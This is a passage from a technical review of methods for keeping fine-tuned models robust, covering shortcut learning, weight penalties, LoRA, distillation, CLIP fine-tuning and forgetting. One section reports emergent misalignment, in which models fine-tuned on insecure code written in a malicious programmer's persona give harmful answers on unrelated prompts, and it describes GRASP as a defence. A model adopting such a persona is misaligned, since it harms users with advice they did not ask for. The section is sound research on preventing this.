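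The authors propose that fine-tuning puts broad task knowledge into the strong directions and less consistent regularities, including shortcuts, into the weak ones. Their evidence is the effect of deleting the weak directions. The singular values show no such division. They decline gradually and look alike on every dataset, and it takes 73 to 78 percent of the directions to account for 90 percent of the update's energy. The pattern may not extend to images, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that deleting weak directions in CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lowered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

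### A planted marker and the return to the base model

Sun and Troitskii also measured shortcut reliance before and after fine-tuning. They put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in the training data and none of the positive ones. In the test data, half the reviews of each kind carried the marker. Before fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model judged about 88 percent of the test reviews correctly, with almost no difference between groups. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was about 51 percent and the gap between groups was 83 percentage points. Fine-tuning had replaced accurate judgments with reliance on the marker, a kind of loss that the BERT experiments could not have detected.

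When the authors kept only the strongest 5 percent of the update's directions, accuracy returned to about 87 percent and the gap shrank to about 4 points. They don't claim to have removed the shortcut selectively in this case. Deleting the entire update would restore the original model, which was already accurate and unaffected by the marker, and accuracy and the gap improved together as they deleted more. On the four ordinary tasks, by contrast, the gap narrowed first while accuracy stayed near its fine-tuned level.

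They acknowledge that a partial return to the base model may also account for some of the gain on the ordinary tasks. Each reduction could come mostly from removing the shortcut, mostly from this return, or from a mixture that varies between models and tasks. The controls are evidence against a pure return, since deleting weak or random directions also moves the model back towards its original weights but lowers accuracy more. A more direct test, which the three baselines do not include, would be to shrink the whole update evenly, as WiSE-FT does, until accuracy is the same, and then compare the gaps.

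### Emergent misalignment as a learned shortcut

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. Earlier work found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, from May 2026, treats this as shortcut learning. The training examples came from a prompt that asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example combines the task of writing such code with the persona of a malicious programmer.

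The paper describes a model's answer as a mixture over personas:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Before fine-tuning, the likely persona depends on the prompt. Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to code. An earlier experiment supports this account. When the training data presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

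Calling emergent misalignment a shortcut stretches the usual meaning of the term. On HANS, the shortcut and the core feature lead to different answers to the same question, so the test shows which one the model follows. With emergent misalignment, the unwanted property spreads to other questions. In both cases, something true of all or nearly all the training data is no longer appropriate elsewhere.

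The authors argue that the persona should appear in the strongest direction of a LoRA update, because it pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many different ways. Let s be the average strength of the persona's push, m the size of the average push from the task, and r the number of directions over which that task push is spread. They prove that the update's strongest direction matches the persona's to a degree of at least

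1 − 2m / (s√r) − a noise term that shrinks with more data

where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's push is five times the task's and the task covers 25 directions, the bound is 1 − 2/25, or 0.92, before noise. If the pushes are equally strong and the task covers only four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the persona dominates, which the authors defend on the ground that the pretrained model finds it surprising.

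Their remedy, GRASP, trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and its only purpose is to find the strongest direction, uvᵀ, in each layer's update. The second run starts again from the pretrained model and removes that direction from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Whatever the pretrained model already had along that direction stays in place, and fine-tuning just can't add much to it.

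After ordinary fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers 59.1 percent of the time, or 4.0 percent excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were zero, and the model scored 92.3 percent on the insecure-code task, compared with 93.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. In a small chat model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 percent.

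A third experiment includes a score from before fine-tuning. The authors trained the small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70 percent of it right-leaning, and then asked it about other political topics. The probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 in the pretrained model, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP prevented more than half of the drift. Fine-tuning on this corpus also lowered the quality of the model's financial advice, and GRASP prevented only part of that decline. On a five-point scale, the advice scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

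Here the shortcut seems to be in the strongest direction, whereas Sun and Troitskii place it among the weakest. The training method may explain the difference. GRASP analyses LoRA updates, while Sun and Troitskii found their pattern in models with all the weights updated but not in LoRA models. In their fully fine-tuned models, deleting the strongest directions mainly destroyed performance on the task. A less likely explanation is that a persona runs through every training example, while word overlap has exceptions. The planted marker had no exceptions either, yet the model almost stopped relying on it when only the strongest 5 percent of directions remained.

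## Keeping the model close to its pretrained state during training (from 2022)

GRASP blocks only one chosen direction of the fine-tuning update. Most methods that protect robustness during training try to keep the whole model near its pretrained state. Some limit how far the weights move, and others limit how much the features or outputs change. One widely used method instead keeps using the pretraining objective during fine-tuning.

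### Penalties on the weights

The simplest method, L2-SP, dates from 2018. It adds a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights θ and the pretrained weights θ₀:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In practice, each training step first makes an ordinary update, giving weights θ̃, and then pulls them part of the way back to the start. With learning rate α, the second part is

θ ← θ̃ − λα(θ̃ − θ₀)

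In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) fine-tuned a CLIP model on DomainNet's clip art with different penalty strengths (λ) and tested it on four other kinds of picture. With no penalty, the weights ended 0.59 from their starting point and OOD accuracy was 41.3 percent. Setting λ to 0.001 cut the distance to 0.34, but OOD accuracy was almost unchanged at 41.1 percent. With λ at 0.1, the weights hardly moved, and accuracy fell to 14.9 percent OOD and 27.3 percent ID.

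That last result looks odd because zero-shot CLIP does well on DomainNet. The network probably started with an untrained head, and the strong penalty kept the head too close to its starting weights to learn a working classifier.

Tian and colleagues think L2-SP fails because it restrains every layer all the time. Their alternative, selective projection decay (SPD), restrains a layer only when going further in the same direction would raise the loss. If g is the layer's gradient, this is the case when −gᵀ(θ − θ₀) is negative. The method then applies

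θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), with r = max(0, γ_new − γ_old) / γ_new

where γ_old and γ_new are the layer's distances from its pretrained weights before and after the ordinary update. Suppose an update takes a layer from a distance of 1 to 1.25. Then r is 0.2, and with λ = 1 the method pulls the layer back to 1. With λ = 2, it pulls the layer back to 0.75.

On the clip-art task, SPD with λ = 1.5 and L2-SP both ended at a distance of 0.34 from the pretrained weights, but SPD scored 45.3 percent OOD and 80.7 percent ID, compared with 41.1 and 78.9 for L2-SP. Among the SPD runs, distance and OOD accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, which Tian and colleagues present as evidence for staying close. The L2-SP runs show that reducing the distance isn't enough, and that which changes the method allows also matters.

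After fine-tuning on ImageNet, SPD scored 84.2 percent in-distribution (ID) and averaged 50.1 percent out-of-distribution (OOD) on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 83.7 and 46.0 percent, and L2-SP scored 83.4 and 46.1 percent. (The paper lists 47.0 as the OOD average for ordinary fine-tuning, but its four scores average 46.0.) Averaging the weights after training gave a much higher OOD average, 55.6 percent, but lowered ID accuracy to 80.9 percent.

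### Low-rank updates

LoRA restricts the form of the update. It freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W₀, so that a layer with input x computes

h = W₀x + W_up W_down x

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank of 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The low rank limits the number of directions in which the layer can change, but not how far it can change in each one.

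LoRA and distance penalties only partly prevent language models from losing general abilities. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models facts about invented authors and then retested them on four general benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on the new facts (%) and the average change on the benchmarks (points).

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, benchmarks | Llama 3 8B, new facts | Llama 3 8B, benchmarks |
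|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Distance penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

FINCH, the team's own method, adjusts the learning rate instead of adding a penalty. The team proved that the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. FINCH therefore sets the learning rate to κ/√loss, where κ is a constant, so the model takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones as it falls. Averaging the weights after training, which works well for CLIP, did worse here than ordinary fine-tuning, with drops of 15.7 and 20.2 points.

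These benchmarks measure forgetting, and the evidence for LoRA is weaker on known shortcuts. In *FiLoRA* (2026), LoRA models and fully fine-tuned models both changed many of their answers when the experimenters removed the cues associated with shortcuts. LoRA brought no real benefit in Sun and Troitskii's experiment on toxic comments either. For images, Kim and colleagues report that methods that train only a few added weights perform much worse than robust fine-tuning methods under distribution shift.

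One result from Tian and colleagues is more favourable. They used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter Google model, to answer questions about images. They then tested it on VQA-CE, a set of questions for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 54.4 to 86.3 percent on ordinary questions and from 30.7 to 71.7 percent on VQA-CE, so the gap shrank from 24 to 15 points. However, the model was weak at the task before fine-tuning, and the experiment has no fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

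### Matching the pretrained model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher is the pretrained model, distillation limits how much fine-tuning changes the student's outputs, even if its weights change a lot.

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, compare distillation with L2-SP and plain fine-tuning in a linear model, where each has an exact solution. The image encoder is a matrix W that starts at W₀, and the text encoder stays frozen. X contains the training images and Y the features that fine-tuning should give them, which come from their captions. Plain fine-tuning minimises ½‖WX − Y‖². L2-SP adds (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖², and distillation adds (λ/2)‖WX − W₀X‖². Let P project onto the directions present in the training images, and let W\* be the smallest matrix that solves the new task. The solutions are:

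- Plain fine-tuning: W = W₀(I − P) + W\*
- L2-SP: W = (YXᵀ + λW₀)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹
- Distillation: W = W₀(I − P) + (λW₀P + W\*) / (1 + λ)

Plain fine-tuning, distillation and L2-SP all leave the weights unchanged in directions that are absent from the training images. In the directions that are present, plain fine-tuning discards the old weights completely, distillation keeps a share λ/(1 + λ) of them, and L2-SP keeps λ/(s² + λ), where s² measures how strongly a direction appears in the data. With λ = 1, distillation keeps half of the old weights in each of these directions, while L2-SP keeps a tenth where s² is 9 and nine tenths where s² is 1/9. L2-SP therefore keeps the least in the directions that dominate the fine-tuning data, and a shortcut found in nearly every image could be one of them.

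Here the text encoder serves as a frozen head, and fine-tuning does damage by overwriting what the model learned in pretraining along the directions spanned by the fine-tuning data. This differs from the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues analysed.

The team tested the prediction on coloured digits. They trained a small image-and-text model to match grey handwritten digits with captions such as "the digit 7". They then fine-tuned its image encoder on a new task in which 95 percent of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 95 percent of those from 5 to 9 were blue. Plain fine-tuning reached 98.5 percent accuracy on the new task, but accuracy on the original grey digits fell from 96.8 to 59.0 percent. The reported loss on the grey digits was 13.6 percent with a weight penalty, 1.8 percent with distillation from the pretrained model and 0.1 percent with a teacher that changed during training.

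These figures measure how well each network remembers grey digits, not how much it relies on the colour shortcut in the new task. Measuring that reliance would require testing the networks on blue 2s and red 7s.

A fixed teacher also keeps the student just short of W\*. Many methods instead use a moving average of the student's recent weights, but this average ends up too close to the student to restrain it. TRACER's teacher averages the student's weights over the whole training run, counting the beginning and end more heavily. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that the student then converges to W\* in the training directions and keeps its old weights in the others. In the linear model, however, plain fine-tuning reaches the same solution, so the theorem can't explain why TRACER would be more robust. Any advantage must come from stopping before the student converges or from something the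 linear model leaves out.

### Keeping CLIP's training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP replaces the caption-matching objective with one that only asks for the right class. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, keep the original objective. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" and continues to train both encoders to match images with captions. For a batch of images with features fᵢ and captions with features gᵢ, the loss is

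−Σᵢ [ ln( exp(fᵢ·gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ/τ) ) + ln( exp(fᵢ·gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ·gᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. As Kim and colleagues point out, the loss wrongly treats two images of lemons in the same batch as mismatches for each other's captions.

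The preprint *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) reports that, across seven OOD datasets, FLYP scored 4.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and over a point higher than LP-FT. It does not settle why such a simple change works so well.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent and its effective robustness in points, calculated from its ImageNetV2 score using the line given earlier. The last column is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A.

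| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Effective robustness on V2 | Average over four variants (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | +6.5 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8 | +0.2 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | +0.2 | 57.3 |
| Distillation from the pretrained model | 82.1 | +1.8 | 59.6 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | +0.5 | 60.6 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | +1.9 | 65.5 |

TRACER trains with both CLIP's objective and distillation, and it beat FLYP by nearly 5 points under shift. Its OOD accuracy was 6 points above the zero-shot model's, but it kept less than a third of that model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The gain over FLYP also depends on the network, since both methods scored 42.7 percent under shift on a CLIP model built on ResNet-50.

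Results for the same method vary widely between papers. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, and its L2-SP model scored 75.5 percent ID and 62.4 percent OOD. That is 7 points lower on ImageNet and 5 points higher under shift than in the table, as one would expect from a stronger penalty. The two papers also differ by 8 points on the OOD accuracy of Lipsum-FT, Nam and colleagues' method for preserving the match between images and random text. The papers' learning rates differed by up to a factor of three, which may explain part of the difference.

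*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* also tested a penalty on changes in the model's features for the training images. The penalty raised OOD accuracy from 54.1 to 60.5 percent on ViT-B/16 but made almost no difference on the ResNet-50 model. The paper argues that small changes in weights or features don't guarantee stable answers on unfamiliar images. Its own method trains the model to match the pretrained model's outputs on distorted copies of the training images, and to answer consistently on each original and its distorted copy. This raised OOD accuracy above the zero-shot level on both networks.

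### Pretrained features include shortcuts

All these methods assume that the pretrained state is worth preserving. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Risk Minimization*, object that some pretrained features are shortcuts, and that a method which preserves everything preserves those too. In their example, CLIP gave a photograph of a balance beam a score of 0.367 for how well it matched the caption "An image of balance beam". The score dropped to 0.262 when they changed the background but rose to 0.395 when they changed the beam. With a caption describing a long, thin piece of wood or metal above the ground, the score started at 0.286, barely changed when they changed the background, and fell to 0.123 when they changed the beam.

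Their method, DRM, uses such descriptions to choose what to preserve:

1. GPT-4 writes a short description of what each class looks like, leaving out its surroundings.
2. The pretrained CLIP model scores every training image against the descriptions. The method rescales the scores so that the best-matching image in each class gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
3. These scores become soft labels. If an image scores 0.3 for its own class, the other classes share the remaining 0.7.
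4. Fine-tuning minimises FLYP's loss on the ordinary captions plus λ times a second loss, which compares the model's predictions from the descriptions with the soft labels.
5. At test time, the model combines its predictions from both sets of captions.

The second loss does not reward the model for being certain about an image when only the background reveals the class. The first still lets it use the background, which can help when the object is hard to see.

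With ViT-B/16, DRM scored 82.0 percent on ImageNet and 63.2 percent on the five variants. FLYP scored 82.6 and 60.2, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 81.4 and 54.8. On the iWildCam wildlife photographs, the OOD score (F1, averaged over the species) was 40.0 for DRM, 35.6 for FLYP and 35.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The descriptions account for only part of DRM's gain. With a larger CLIP model on iWildCam, FLYP scored 41.9 OOD and DRM scored 49.2. A version of DRM that used ordinary captions throughout scored 45.1, so close to half of the gain came from distillation alone. Full DRM also scored 45.1 when it used only the ordinary captions at test time, so the rest of the gain depended on classifying with the descriptions. Li and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on a known shortcut, so the evidence that DRM reduces shortcut reliance is indirect.

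Even preserving only the good features wouldn't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang et al. (2023), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You*, conclude that pretraining helps models extrapolate to new kinds of input but generally doesn't protect them from biased training data. They found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias could produce a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset that had the bias. In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues choose each layer's learning rate and the weights of the loss terms by measuring accuracy on a small out-of-distribution validation set. This avoids deciding in advance what to preserve, but a developer would need to have such a set.

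### Does distance from the base model predict the loss?

Much of the evidence for keeping language models close to their pretrained state comes from comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen 2.5 model both ways on maths, science questions and tool use. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, while RL hardly changed them.

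They explain the difference by how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the original model, measured by the KL divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) )

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y. To compare this measure with others, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. KL on the digits accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of weight change accounted for 34 to 58 percent and measures of feature change for 52 to 55 percent. In the language models, KL accounted for 71 percent.

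In the digit task, any even digit is a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" a probability of 0.2, and the odd digits 0.2 in total. Rewarding correct answers moves the network towards 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8", a KL of only 0.22 from the original. Supervised training that always uses the label "8" leads to a KL of 1.61. (Both figures use KL(π ‖ π₀), the direction in the paper's proof, which predicted forgetting almost as well as the other direction.) Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep KL as small as possible forgot even less than RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns to give, and supervised training can have it too.

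Later tests support the finding that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they give weaker support for KL as a general predictor of forgetting. *GFT* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning moved a small maths model further from its starting point and made it forget more than RL did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that RL causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher KL was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation is based on only six runs.

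*TMS* (2026) proves that if a test scores answers from 0 to 1, fine-tuning can change the average score by at most the average of √(2 KL) over the test's prompts. A KL of 0.02 would allow a change of up to 0.2. Because the bound depends on the KL on the test's own prompts, it doesn't show that a small KL on the fine-tuning task protects other abilities.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that RL after supervised fine-tuning mainly restored out-of-distribution ability that the model had lost, and could not do so if the supervised stage had gone on too long.

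These experiments measure forgetting or general OOD performance, and KL on the fine-tuning data cannot identify shortcut reliance. For example, on the film reviews in which Sun and Troitskii planted a marker, a model that uses the review text and one that uses only the marker could give identical answers on the training data. They would then have the same KL from the original model, and RL would reward both equally. Shuieh and colleagues compared three training methods on data with planted shortcuts, but none had the model learn from its own newly generated answers. A direct test would train the same model with supervised fine-tuning and with RL on data containing a known shortcut until both versions were equally accurate, then compare them on examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

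## Whether larger pretraining leaves more robustness after fine-tuning (from 2023)

Methods that keep a model close to its pretrained state can only preserve the robustness it gained in pretraining, so more pretraining data should leave more robustness after fine-tuning. Some earlier results suggested this, since larger pretraining sets usually raised the peak of effective robustness during fine-tuning, and larger language models relied less on word overlap. But two studies of fine-tuned image models seem to contradict each other. In one, the amount of pretraining data was the main thing that made the models robust, while in the other, the models with the most pretraining data lost by far the most robustness.

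### Quantity mattered more than diversity

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used iWildCam. Miller and colleagues had found that, on this dataset, networks pretrained on ImageNet lie on a higher line than networks trained from scratch. The task is to identify which of 182 species appears in a photograph from an automatic camera. The fine-tuning set has 129,809 images. The ID test images come from the same cameras on other days, and the OOD images come from cameras the model has never seen. The score is macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

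The team changed one property of the pretraining data at a time. For each version, they pretrained various standard networks, fine-tuned them on iWildCam, and checked where the new line fell.

- Quantity: Fewer pretraining images meant a lower line. With 25,000 images, about a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, the networks were still clearly more robust than ones trained from scratch. With 5,000 the advantage was gone.
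- More classes or more images per class: With the total fixed at 60,000 images, having four times as many classes was no better or worse than having four times as many images in each. The same held at 300,000.
- Variety within a class: The team built 16 broad classes, such as "bird", from 4, 8 or 12 narrower ones. This made no difference.
- Subject: Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 classes of animals, although iWildCam contains only animals.
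- Detail of the labels: Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered the line slightly, and merging them into 17 lowered it more. Even 5 classes beat training from scratch.

Diversity must matter somewhat, since pretraining on computer-generated fractals gave much less robustness than pretraining on the same number of photographs. But 150,000 pictures from an image generator worked about as well as 150,000 photographs.

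In Ramanujan and colleagues' study, the benefit of more pretraining data also levelled off at about a million images. They fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million captioned images, and all of them fell on the same robustness trend line as models pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million.

iWildCam may be an unusually favourable case, too. Effective robustness there showed no particular trend over the epochs of fine-tuning, whereas Andreassen and colleagues had watched it fade on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. As on satellite images, pretraining gave no separate line on most pairs of picture types in DomainNet. It did when networks learned from infographics and had to recognise sketches, but there, merging ImageNet's classes into 232 wiped out nearly all of the benefit. The ranking of what matters in pretraining data may therefore change from one shift to another.

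### Fine-tuning on one variant and testing on the other seven

Hwang and colleagues built ImageNet-RIB, short for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark, from eight variants of ImageNet. Five are the ones described earlier. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are ImageNet photographs converted by software, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage. The benchmark fine-tunes a model on one variant, tests it on the other seven, and repeats this until each variant has served once as the training set. The robustness improvement for training set i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

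RIᵢ = (1/7) Σ (accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i − accuracy on j before), summed over the seven sets j ≠ i

The mean of the eight values, mRI, is the model's overall score. Zero means that the model kept its OOD accuracy.

Every model in the main comparison had already been trained on ImageNet after its original pretraining, and kept the head from that stage. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the eight variants before fine-tuning, and mRI in points. All the models are ViT-B/16. "Augmented" means the original training used altered copies of the images. OpenAI's set is the 400 million captioned images used to train the original CLIP.

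| Original pretraining | Accuracy before | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, augmented | 42.7 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | 50.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, augmented | 57.8 | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's set | 60.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion images) | 61.5 | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 | −21.6 |

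Full fine-tuning left the LAION-2B model with an average of 23.4 percent, compared with 44.0 for the model that had only ever seen ImageNet.

LP-FT recovered only one point, which is a problem for feature distortion as an explanation. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the damage begins with a head that doesn't fit the features, but these heads already fitted ImageNet's classes before LP-FT trained them further ahead of the full fine-tuning. Most of the loss must still have occurred in the features, since linear probing, which doesn't change them, led to a loss of only 2 points, though it also learned the new images less well. Hwang and colleagues found that one layer in the middle of the network had changed especially sharply, but freezing that layer made the result worse, at −50.1.

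Averaging with equal weights recovered less than half of the loss. The best average kept a tenth of the fine-tuning update and scored −2.4, but the team picked that ratio using the test results.

### Possible causes of the collapse

The LAION-2B model's higher starting point can't explain why it lost 38 points, because the augmented ImageNet-21K model started less than 4 points lower and lost only 5.5. It also can't explain why the LAION-2B model ended up below models that had started far behind it.

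Small fine-tuning sets are a more likely cause. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on progressively smaller samples of ImageNet's training images, its accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the variants. They also fine-tuned the models from the table on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs per class. The LAION-2B model lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R, while the ImageNet model gained 2.9. This result also rules out the cartoons and sketches as the cause, because the validation set contains ordinary photographs of the kind all these models had already trained on. Ordinary overfitting seems unlikely too, because the two CLIP models learned the new images more slowly than the augmented ImageNet-21K model and lost robustness early on.

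The three smaller pretraining sets in the table have class labels and the two largest have captions, so the table can't separate the effect of size from that of the training method. CLIP models all train on captions, so comparing them helps separate the two. With a smaller network, ViT-B/32, and caption-based heads, mRI was −7.3 after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, −23.8 after 400 million and −33.0 after 2 billion. Fine-tuning the same networks on photographs of 196 types of car cut the average on the variants from 38.6 to 28.6 percent for the smallest pretraining set and from 48.7 to 4.8 percent for the largest. Captions alone therefore don't cause the collapse. The network also matters. After pretraining on LAION-2B, a ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, lost 16.9 points, while ViT-B/16 lost 37.4.

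All these numbers come from one fine-tuning recipe, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001, which is a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. People who fine-tune CLIP for robustness normally use AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, with a rate near 0.00001. The latest version of the paper tests this alternative. The table gives mRI under three recipes and, for two of them, the average accuracy on the variants, calculated by adding mRI to the starting accuracy.

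| Original pretraining | SGD, 0.001 | Accuracy after | AdamW, 0.001 | AdamW, 0.00001 | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, augmented | +1.3 | 44.0 | −30.5 | +1.7 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, augmented | −5.5 | 52.3 | −49.2 | −2.2 | 55.6 |
| OpenAI's set | −38.0 | 22.6 | −58.6 | −5.7 | 54.9 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | 23.4 | −56.1 | −4.8 | 56.7 |

With the gentler AdamW recipe, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1, while still fitting 99.7 percent of its training images. The harsher recipe made every model collapse, including the two pretrained on class labels, so the collapse isn't limited to CLIP. Lowering the learning rate is not enough by itself, since with SGD, rates down to 0.00005 only delayed the loss.

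Hwang and colleagues conclude that the severity depends on the optimiser and learning rate together, but that the order of the pretraining sets does not. That is fair for the size of the loss, since the two CLIP models still lose the most, but not for the accuracy that remains. With the gentler recipe, the LAION-2B model has the highest OOD accuracy of the four after fine-tuning, though only by about a point. It also leads among three CLIP models that keep their caption-based heads and skip the ImageNet stage. Under the gentler recipe, these models lost between 0.9 and 2.6 points, and the LAION-2B model stayed about 3 points ahead of the other two, whereas under SGD it had finished behind the LAION-400M model.

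The fine-tuning sets are equally small under every recipe, so a small set can't cause a 38-point loss unless the recipe is also too aggressive for the model.

### How far the two findings agree

The studies use different measures, but that explains less than one might expect. Ramanujan and colleagues measured effective robustness against networks trained from scratch, and Hwang and colleagues measured each model against its own earlier self. A model can lose much of what it had and still beat one that never had any pretraining. However, Hwang and colleagues also calculated effective robustness under the SGD recipe, and the LAION-2B model again came out worst, at −31.7 points compared with −17.6 and −18.5 for the augmented ImageNet and ImageNet-21K models. (All three are negative partly because some of the fine-tuning sets lack many of the classes in the test sets.)

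The range of pretraining sizes explains more of the conflict. Ramanujan and colleagues based their case for quantity on pretraining sets of up to about 1.3 million images, which is roughly where ImageNet-RIB begins. In ImageNet-RIB, going from 1.3 million to 14 million images raised accuracy after fine-tuning, even with SGD. The conflict is therefore limited to CLIP models, which did only as well on iWildCam as networks pretrained on ImageNet.

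Those CLIP models had two advantages over the ones in ImageNet-RIB. iWildCam has about 700 training images per species on average, though very unevenly spread, compared with 10 per class in ImageNetV2 and 150 in ImageNet-R. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned them with AdamW. These two differences probably explain most of the disagreement. Nobody has explained why CLIP models lost 5 or 6 points when the augmented ImageNet-21K model lost 2 under the same recipe. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B model on iWildCam with both optimisers, and on samples of different sizes, would show how much the optimiser and the amount of data each contribute.

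Neither study separates the effect of a shortcut from other changes in the data. Each camera in iWildCam has its own background, which a model could use to guess the species, but images from a new camera also differ in lighting, viewpoint and the mix of animals.

### Language models pretrained for too long

Language models show a similar fragility. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the later versions were always better. The team then fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations, tuning the learning rate separately for each version. Afterward, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (word pieces) did about 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on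 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version performed only as well as a version with half its pretraining. The team calls this effect catastrophic overtraining.

They did not see this effect in OLMo-7B, a larger model, at up to 3 trillion tokens. This work also uses "OOD" for any general test unrelated to following instructions, so the losses are closer to forgetting than to the losses caused by distribution shifts in ImageNet's variants.

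To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models and added random noise to their weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise hurt it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models that had been pretrained longer. Longer pretraining thus improves a model but makes any later change to it more harmful, and past some point the harm outweighs the improvement.

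A linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ be the strength of the next feature, d the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

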